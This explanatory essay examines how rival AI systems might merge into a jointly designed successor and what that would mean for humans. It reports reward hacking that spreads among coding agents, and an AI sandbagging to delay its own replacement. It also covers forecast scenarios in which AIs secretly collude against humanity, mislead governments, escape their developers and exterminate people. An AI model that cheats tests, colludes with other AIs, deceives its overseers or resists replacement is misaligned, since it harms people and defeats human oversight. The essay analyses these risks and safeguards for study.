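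In *Utility Engineering*, researchers also asked models to rate futures in which their preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strongest preferences. The researchers caution that this does not show present models actively resisting changes. If models did begin to act on their preferences, a founder with this attitude could still accept a merger when war or trade would give it less of what it wanted, but it would have a reason to bargain for a successor that closely resembled it.

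### Averaging two neural networks

Engineers can already combine networks trained for different purposes. The technique closest to a merger is the *rewarded soup*, which Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) developed to balance conflicting aims in one model. A *reward* is a score used in training to rate a network's output. People may want a summary to be both complete and accurate, for example, but engineers who train with a single reward have to decide in advance how much each quality matters.

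The researchers make two copies of a trained language model, then train one to write complete summaries and the other to write accurate ones. They then average the strength of each connection across the two networks. If a connection has a strength of 0.50 in the first network and 0.54 in the second, an equal mixture gives it 0.52, while a mixture with 75% of the first gives it 0.51. The result is a single network that takes no more computation to run than either original.

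The usual alternative is to train a new network on a weighted sum of the two rewards. A developer who wanted to offer eleven balances between completeness and accuracy would have to train eleven networks this way. With a rewarded soup, two are enough, because the developer can choose the balance after training them.

The success of averaging is surprising because a neural network's output does not normally change in proportion to its internal numbers. In the summarisation tests, the averaged networks did better on the two rewards than a straight-line compromise between the two specialised networks' scores. They also did about as well as networks trained on weighted sums of the rewards. On a combined measure where lower is better, the averaged networks scored 0.367 for news articles and 1.176 for Reddit posts, while the networks trained on weighted sums scored 0.340 and 1.186. The method also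 worked when the researchers averaged four assistants trained on different rewards, or five networks that wrote captions for images.

Merging two networks by averaging their weights depends on both having started from the same network, because networks can do the same job with completely different weights. For example, one tiny network might multiply its input by 1 and then by 2, while another multiplies it by −1 and then by −2. Both double their input, but averaging their weights gives 0 and 0, so the merged network always outputs zero.

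Copies of one trained network avoid this if further training changes them only slightly. If one copy multiplies its input by 1 and then by 2, and the other by 1.1 and then by 2.1, their average multiplies by 1.05 and then by 2.05. It turns an input of 1 into about 2.15, almost exactly halfway between the copies' outputs of 2 and 2.31. Rame and colleagues explain their results similarly and note that averaging fails for networks trained separately from scratch. Researchers have tried rearranging the internal units of such networks to match each other, but had only moderate success by 2023.

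Two companies' AIs would usually start from different networks and might have different numbers of internal connections, so there might be no way to match up their connections for averaging. Training a new network on a weighted sum of the two rewards would avoid this problem. This older method is also closer to Dai's proposal, because the founders would build a successor to pursue both goals instead of relying on an average of their own networks to combine those goals.

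Neither method is yet a merger between rivals. Humans choose the rewards, train the networks and set the weights. The networks do not bargain, give up resources or consent to the result. The original networks also still exist afterward, so the developer can mix them again with different weights. A rival AI that had agreed to a 60–40 compromise would need some assurance that nobody could change it to 90–10.

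*Utility Engineering* describes a more direct way to change a model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues used American census data to create profiles of imaginary citizens and had a language model simulate their preferences in an assembly. They then rewrote another model's utilities to match the assembly's, which reduced that model's political bias, including in situations not covered in training. The resulting AI had a deliberately chosen mixture of many parties' preferences, but the parties were simulated and the researchers decided how to combine them.

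### Bargaining and shared habits among agents

If present AIs rarely have ambitions of their own, their dealings with one another mainly show how well they pursue goals that people assign them. Tewolde and colleagues, for example, set the payoffs in their experiments with mediators and contracts. Enforceable contracts greatly improved the results, which suggests that language models can recognise and use a good bargain. But a model can do this without having any goal that lasts beyond the game.

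In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) say that private information can cause bargaining problems among AIs, much as Fearon does for states. They also complain that developers mostly test AIs in isolation, and warn that groups of AIs might develop goals that no individual member has. Such a goal would differ from one produced by a merger, because no founders would have chosen it and it might serve none of them.

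Agents can pick up habits from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with six main models and 20,111 agents, each a copy of a model working on a task. Each agent had to write a program that would pass a set of tests, but one test was faulty and no correct program could pass it. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code designed to get past the faulty test.

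Only 7% of agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw one in the record still cheated.

Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours but no label showed whether that work had been accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, when the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

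The copying has simpler explanations than many agents coming to share a goal. An accepted cheat shows an agent a method that works and suggests that whoever checks the work will allow it. Agents cheated about as often when the cheater posted a message recommending the cheat (53 of 84) as when there was no message (54 of 84). An honest agent's warning reduced the number to 18. The agents were responding to evidence about what worked and what the rules allowed, which did not require them to care about anything new.

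The habit also depended on what the agents could read. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks of 256, all 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem followed the rule. The agents' underlying neural networks never changed, so the effect could last only as long as an agent could read the earlier work or notes about it.

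The agents also did not start with rival goals. Most were copies of the same model with the same instructions, and one way of doing the task displaced another. In a merger, by contrast, each founder keeps its own goal and agrees only to a compromise. Two AIs could adopt identical habits and still have different goals.

Vaid's experiments suggest that founders who tested a compromise agent only in isolation could badly misjudge what it would do among other agents. One model almost always followed the rule when it worked alone, but broke it almost every time after seeing one successful violation. The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a cheat accepted. But Vaid also cites an experiment by other researchers in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so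 good behaviour in one setting may be weak evidence of how a related model would behave in another.

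## What happens to humans when AIs merge

If the most powerful AIs merged, the new agent would control most of what people depend on, from power stations to armies. How people fared would depend on whether its goal gave any weight to human goals. The merging AIs might leave humans out, or one of them might be an aligned AI that bargains for humans. The merged agent might also provide for humans because they need so little.

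### Why humans might have no part in the deal

In 2022 Yudkowsky imagined twenty superintelligences with different utility functions sharing a world with humanity. He thought they would obviously cooperate with each other but not with humans. People cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, so they cannot tell which of its promises it will keep. They also have no code of their own for it to inspect.

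The forum essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes a scenario in which companies have built several equally capable AIs, none of them reliably aligned, and hope to stay safe by setting them against each other. The AIs could instead agree to get rid of humanity and then merge. Humans could not join this agreement, because people who don't know how to align an AI cannot tell from the merged agent's code whether it contains their values. An AI that had solved alignment could teach them the solution, but it would then have to share the universe with one more party. Humans would also struggle to tell a real solution from a fake.

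However, each AI would gain very little by leaving humans out. If twenty AIs shared everything equally, each would get 5%. With humans as an equal twenty-first party, each would get about 4.8%. Even a modest threat from humans could persuade the AIs to accept the smaller share. People who still controlled the AIs' electricity would have such a threat, but they would lose it once AIs ran the power stations.

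Humans might also be able to check more than Yudkowsky suggests if they could ask for a proof, as a weak AI could when dealing with a strong one. But nobody can yet define "treats people well" precisely enough to prove that an AI does.

The essay's main argument is an analogy that does not depend on code. Two industrial nations arrive in the territory of a small tribe. Because the nations hate each other, a clever member of the tribe offers to lead one nation's soldiers into a trap in return for protection. The offer is reasonable, but the two nations meet each other far more often than either meets the tribe. One hints at the offer to gain an advantage in another dispute, the other makes a better offer, and they divide the territory between them. Superintelligences could likewise exchange thousands of proposals while humans were still reading the first.

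The essay also suggests that superintelligences would reason more alike as they improved, and so could predict each other without communicating. It compares them to two criminals who know each other well enough to invent the same alibi when questioned separately, while a third, whom they hardly know, gives a different story. Predicting each other would help AIs cooperate once they had an obvious plan. It would help less with dividing the gains, since two identical drivers in a game of Chicken might both refuse to swerve.

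### The comparison with European empires

Kokotajlo made the colonial comparison in a 2019 reply to Dai. He imagined a Native American adviser who plans to sign treaties, rely on the balance of power, and benefit from the rules that European nations use to keep the peace among themselves. This would have been a disastrous mistake, because the Europeans fought each other constantly and still divided up much of the world. Kokotajlo thought humans who relied on law among AIs, as Hanson recommended, could make the same mistake.

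The Berlin Conference of 1884–85 supports part of this argument. The World History Encyclopedia notes that the organisers invited no African states. The Europeans agreed to recognise a claim only if the claimant already had effective control of the region, though the conference did not itself divide the continent. The rule gave them a way to settle disputes with each other without giving Africans any say in who ruled them.

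Kokotajlo (2020) describes an earlier case, in which Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor, ruled through him for a time, then murdered him and took the capital with the help of some Inca generals. The Spanish later fought each other while holding on to the empire. Neither this infighting nor the generals' alliance with Pizarro gave the Incas their country back.

Some weaker countries did benefit from European rivalry. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent partly because Britain and France both wanted a buffer between their colonies. It would have lost this value if Britain and France had merged. Ethiopia bought European rifles and used them to defeat an Italian army in 1896. The colonial record shows that rivals can cooperate against a weaker party, but also why that party might prefer them to remain rivals.

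Kokotajlo and Hanson argued about this again in 2022. Kokotajlo expected AIs to gang up on humans as humans had ganged up on horses. Hanson found it plausible that AIs would become powerful but doubted that they would naturally unite against people. He argued that each AI would start out working for particular people, whereas horses did not build humans or bring them into a horse society to serve particular horses.

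Kokotajlo answered with a story about Atlantis, an island whose cliffs keep invaders out. Starting in 1500, the islanders admit Europeans as slaves, servants and craftsmen. Religious law forbids the islanders to learn how European technology works, just as humans might be unable to keep up with AI research. By 1800 Europeans outnumber islanders a hundred to one and run almost the whole economy. Kokotajlo found it implausible that the islanders would still be in control. The story is a good reply to the idea that AIs are safe if they start as servants, but a weaker reply to Hanson's doubt about a coalition, because it doesn't explain why Europeans who served different islanders would side with each other.

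### An aligned AI among the founders

Humans might not need to negotiate for themselves if one of the AIs did it for them. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that people would probably be safer with many superintelligences than with one. In their thought experiment, each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If a single superintelligence defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it is aligned. If a large number survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned and can speak up for humans. Humans might also gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

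With only ten AIs, the chance that at least one is aligned would be about 65%, if each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. Companies that copy each other's training methods could give all ten AIs the same flaw. In the extreme case, either all ten are aligned or none are, so having ten AIs is no safer than having one.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that humans could become civilian casualties if the AIs kept fighting. If having separate AIs meant a 1% chance each year of a war that killed everyone, humanity would have about a 40% chance of dying out within fifty years and an 87% chance within two hundred. In that case, a one-time gamble on one AI might be safer. A merger could end the wars, but it would leave humans facing one agent again.

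Most of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's draft concerns a different way for one AI to end up in charge, in which the leading AI attacks before a rival can defend itself. In their simplest model, the attack succeeds if preparing it takes less time than the leader's lead over the rival plus the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. If an attack takes 30 days, the lead is 15 days and a defence takes 3, the rival is ready after 18 days and survives. If an attack takes 6 days and the lead is 60, the leader wins.

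One way to prevent such a conquest is to shorten the leading AI's lead, which should happen naturally if more groups develop advanced AI. But AIs that cannot defeat one another have more reason to merge. A policy that kept several AIs competitive could therefore prevent a conquest and still leave one agent in control. Humans would then depend on what the aligned AI had obtained for them in the merger.

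### How much a small weight is worth

In a hypothetical merger, an aligned AI joins nine others that all want paperclips. The new agent gives human goals a weight of 0.1 and paperclips 0.9. Each utility runs from 0, when that side gets nothing, to 1, when it gets everything it wants. The utility of paperclips is proportional to the resources the agent spends on them.

If human utility also rises evenly with resources, spending another 1% of resources on humans adds 0.001 to the weighted total, while spending it on paperclips adds 0.009. The agent therefore gives humans nothing, just as a plain weighted sum earlier led to a world of paperclips and no thumbtacks. But if humans have everything they want once they control 1% of resources, giving them that 1% adds 0.1 to the total, while spending it on paperclips would add only 0.009, so the agent gives it to humans.

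| How human utility depends on resources | Share that humans get | Resulting human utility |
|---|---|---|
| Rises evenly up to 100% of resources | Nothing | 0 |
| Equals the square root of the share | About 0.3% | About 0.06 |
| Rises evenly and is complete at 1% | 1% | 1 |

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment, a single superintelligence would give humans an expected utility of 0.1 if an aligned one gave them everything and any other gave them nothing. The merger is worse for humans than that gamble in the first two rows and far better in the third. So the argument that many AIs are safer than one can still hold after a merger, but only if human wants are easy enough to satisfy or the founders choose a different rule. Reserving a fixed 10% of resources for humans would give them utilities of 0.1, about 0.32 and 1 in the three rows, which is never worse than the gamble.

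People probably want things of both kinds. Food, health and safety for everyone alive would take a tiny part of the universe's resources, but some people also want as many happy lives as possible, on as many planets as possible. If each kind of want had half of the human weight, the agent in the example would still provide the 1%, because a gain of 0.05 is greater than a loss of 0.009, but it would do nothing for the larger ambition. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai made a related complaint about Hanson's retirement scenario. Even if many humans survived, there would probably be "astronomical waste", meaning most of what the universe could have offered would be lost.

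A comment on *A Common-Sense Case* suggests that several AIs might each be partly aligned, a more hopeful possibility than one perfectly aligned AI among hostile ones. Concern for humanity would be the obvious thing for these AIs to unite around. The commenter compared them to the Allies in the Second World War, who had some common ground in democracy, and expected the remaining AIs to form an opposing coalition.

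Merging could give more influence to a concern for humans that the AIs share. For example, ten equally strong AIs might each give a fifth of their weight to humanity and the rest to a private project. In an equal merger, humanity gets a weight of 0.2 and each project gets only 0.08. If utility rises in proportion to the resources spent on each goal, the merged agent spends everything on humanity. Each founder then gets a utility of 0.2, compared with 0.08 if they all stay separate and each spends its tenth of the resources on its own project. This works only if the AIs care about the same humans in the same way. AIs aligned with different companies or countries might have little in common.

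### Whether humans would be cheap to keep

Humans depend on one star, and the Milky Way has more than 100 billion. If an agent could eventually use the whole galaxy and valued every star equally for its other purposes, it would leave the Sun to humans as long as their survival had more than about a hundred-billionth of the total weight in its goals. A founder would not have to be well aligned to insist on that much. It might be enough for one founder to have picked up a slight fondness for people during training.

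If no founder cared about humans, they would have zero weight in the merged agent's goals, and needing few resources would not protect them. The agent would leave them alone only while removing them would use more resources than it gained, or while it needed something from them. Earth may hold most of the factories, metals and power stations that a new agent can reach in its first years, even though the Sun is a trivial part of the galaxy. A patient agent could work around people until it had resources elsewhere, but an agent in a hurry might not.

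An agent trying to satisfy a goal using few resources may also find a way that people would hate. At the end of the worse ending of *AI 2027*, an AI stores scans of human brains for possible study or revival. It also satisfies some of its drives by breeding human-like creatures that sit in something like offices and happily approve of everything they see. A founder that had secured a small weight for "human approval" could get much the same result.

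### Two versions of Consensus-1

*AI 2027* and a later scenario by the same group end with rival AIs jointly building an agent called Consensus-1. Both scenarios are forecasters' illustrations of how events might unfold, not evidence that AIs would behave this way.

In the ending of *AI 2027* where the United States and China keep racing, the American AI, Agent-5, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent-2, both have goals that conflict with human ones. They secretly agree to support each other against humans. Each warns its own country's military about the other's weapons, and both countries arm themselves rapidly. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace deal under which a jointly designed successor would replace them both and work for the flourishing of both nations. America and China accept and replace the old AIs under international monitoring.

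Consensus-1 is in fact a compromise between the goals of the two AIs. For a while, people enjoy cures for most diseases and a generous income without working. In 2030, Consensus-1 decides that people are getting in the way of its expansion and kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The monitors could have confirmed that the chips were running Consensus-1, but this would not have revealed its goals.

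The AI Futures Project's later scenario includes an aligned AI, Elara-3, which belongs to an American company. Agent-4, another American AI, has escaped after its developers discovered that it was working against them. It copies itself to other countries and allies with China's Deep-2. The two have access to drones, missiles and biological weapons, and threaten to use them unless Elara-3 makes a deal. The three AIs agree that Deep-2 will get 50% of space, Agent-4 will get 25%, Elara-3 will look after the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies, and humans will keep Earth.

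In this version, Consensus-1 only enforces a treaty. Humans settle other star systems but can never have more than a quarter of space.

That is a poor deal for the stronger side. Shortly before the negotiations, Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimated that they had only a 10% chance of taking over the world, so a values handshake would have given them about a tenth of the total. They got three-quarters partly because Elara-3 cared about the people a war would kill and, like those people, disliked risk. If humans valued a quarter of space 95% as highly as all of it, they would prefer the deal to a war with a 90% chance of winning everything, even without counting the deaths. An AI that represents humans faithfully may therefore be easy to threaten.

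A compromise agent may represent only some humans. Elara-3 tells the White House about the division of space, but Agent-4 and Deep-2 hide it from the governments that rely on them. Those governments think they are signing an arms-control treaty. China's leaders and several others later lose power to a world government led by the United States.

The later scenario borrowed Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* after its main author had trouble with endings that left the agent out or gave it a different purpose. Its appearance in both stories is therefore weak evidence that such an agent is likely.

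### Why human control could prevent a merger

Elara-3's makers could still inspect and retrain it. Dai argued in 2019 that this kind of control might put an AI at a disadvantage. A corrigible AI lets certain people shut down or change it and any successor it builds. Suppose it merged with the paperclip AI. If the new agent still obeyed those people, they could delete the paperclip goal right after the merger, so the paperclip AI would refuse to merge. If the new agent didn't obey them, the corrigible AI would have helped end the control it was built to preserve.

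Two corrigible AIs would have a similar problem if they answered to different people. An American company and a Chinese company might both insist on being able to stop the merged agent. If either could stop it alone, each could threaten to do so whenever it wanted something from the other. If both had to agree, one could prevent the other from correcting a dangerous fault. The companies might still negotiate a workable rule, and a corrigible AI could ask its overseers to approve a merger. Dai wrote only that human control would "seemingly" make merging with other kinds of AI impossible. But AIs that don't need permission could merge sooner and on terms that no human would approve.

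How much this matters depends on how much AIs gain by merging. In the earlier example, where the paperclip AI could make 97 paperclips a year by trading and 100 by merging, staying corrigible would reduce output by only 3%. The loss could be much larger if AIs that had merged were able to attack those that could not. Dai concluded that any safety method meant to keep an AI competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs.

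The later Consensus-1 scenario contains a similar dilemma. Two companies let their AIs reason in a form that is faster than text but people cannot read. Elara's developers keep its reasoning in text so they can notice bad behaviour, and they fall behind. They switch only when new research lets them do so without the bad behaviour they had seen before. Dai's dilemma could ease in the same way if researchers invented a form of human control that other AIs would accept in a merger.

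### Possible safeguards

Governments could require human consent to any merger. While people still control the data centres, they could enforce this requirement, since the AIs in *AI 2027* cannot replace themselves until both countries change over their chips. Humans could also bargain over their consent. If a merger would save the AIs a fifth of their resources by preventing a war, they might give up part of that saving in return.

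A veto protects people only if they know what they are approving and can safely refuse. In *AI 2027* they approve a merger because the AIs have misled them about its purpose. In the later scenario, the White House knows about the division of space and accepts it because the alternative may be a world war. Other countries would also want a say. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* warns that the mere belief that an AI was about to take over the world could provoke a first strike, because several militaries have nuclear weapons. A merger approved only by Washington and Beijing might look like such a takeover to the rest of the world.

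A ban on AI-designed successors would be more direct, because joint construction requires the AIs to design a successor. The ban would also have to cover AIs that rewrite themselves, as in Dai's variant. Even then, two AIs could secretly cooperate to get a dangerous design past human inspectors, as Yudkowsky's designer and inspector do.

Some AIs might welcome the ban. Gatlen thinks an AI that did not trust its successor might deliberately work below its ability to put off being replaced, and intuitively estimates a 58% chance that such an AI would delay its successor by at least three months. An AI like this could help humans catch others that broke the ban, but it would have less reason to help once it trusted its own design for a successor.

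Limits on hardware would be easier to check than a ban on designs. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, presents a scenario in which the United States and China make a verified agreement to ban runaway AI self-improvement. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade in which people solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. Kokotajlo told a Lawfare podcast that the plan is deliberately optimistic about governments and assumes they follow its recommendations. It is therefore better read as a proposal than as a forecast.

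Such limits could be very expensive if they came late. In the scenario with Elara-3, governments have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between many of the remaining chips. Making enough new chips that comply with the treaty takes most of a year, and the economy suffers badly in the meantime. Inspectors also have to hope that hidden sites hold less than 5% of the computing power.

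Reliable inspection could also make mergers easier, because a system that lets governments check what an AI's machines are running might let rival AIs check too. The treaty's new chips can run only Consensus-1, so whoever chose Consensus-1's goals also chose what most of the world's AI hardware would do. Hardware limits would protect people better if they restricted what any AI could do and let humans replace the approved program.

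### What people would lose in a kind merger

A merged agent might treat people well and still leave them with nobody else to turn to. When several AIs hold power, a person mistreated by one may be able to get help from another. Rival AIs can also discover things that humans cannot. In the later scenario, the American government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is working against its makers, although Agent-4 has altered its records and human scientists find the results unclear. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent-2 alone understands what Agent-5 is doing, but it makes a deal instead of warning anyone. After the merger, no independent AI is left to give a warning.

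Rival AI agents may refuse to help people, but people can at least offer them something to change sides. If the agents merged, people would have no rivals to bargain with. If people then suspected that the merged agent had begun to neglect them, they would have to rely on its own account or on investigators far less capable than the agent.

People would also lose the power to renegotiate. If someone had fixed humanity's goals in 1800, when slavery was legal in much of the world, an agent faithful to those goals might still be enforcing slavery. An agent could instead follow whatever humans came to want later, but the other founders would probably insist on a limit, because humans might come to want much more. Suppose the founders agreed that 1% of resources would fully satisfy human wants, and after a thousand years people found that they needed 2%. The agent would refuse, because its original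 goal set the limit at 1%. The AIs that had agreed to that limit would no longer exist, so people could not ask them to change it.
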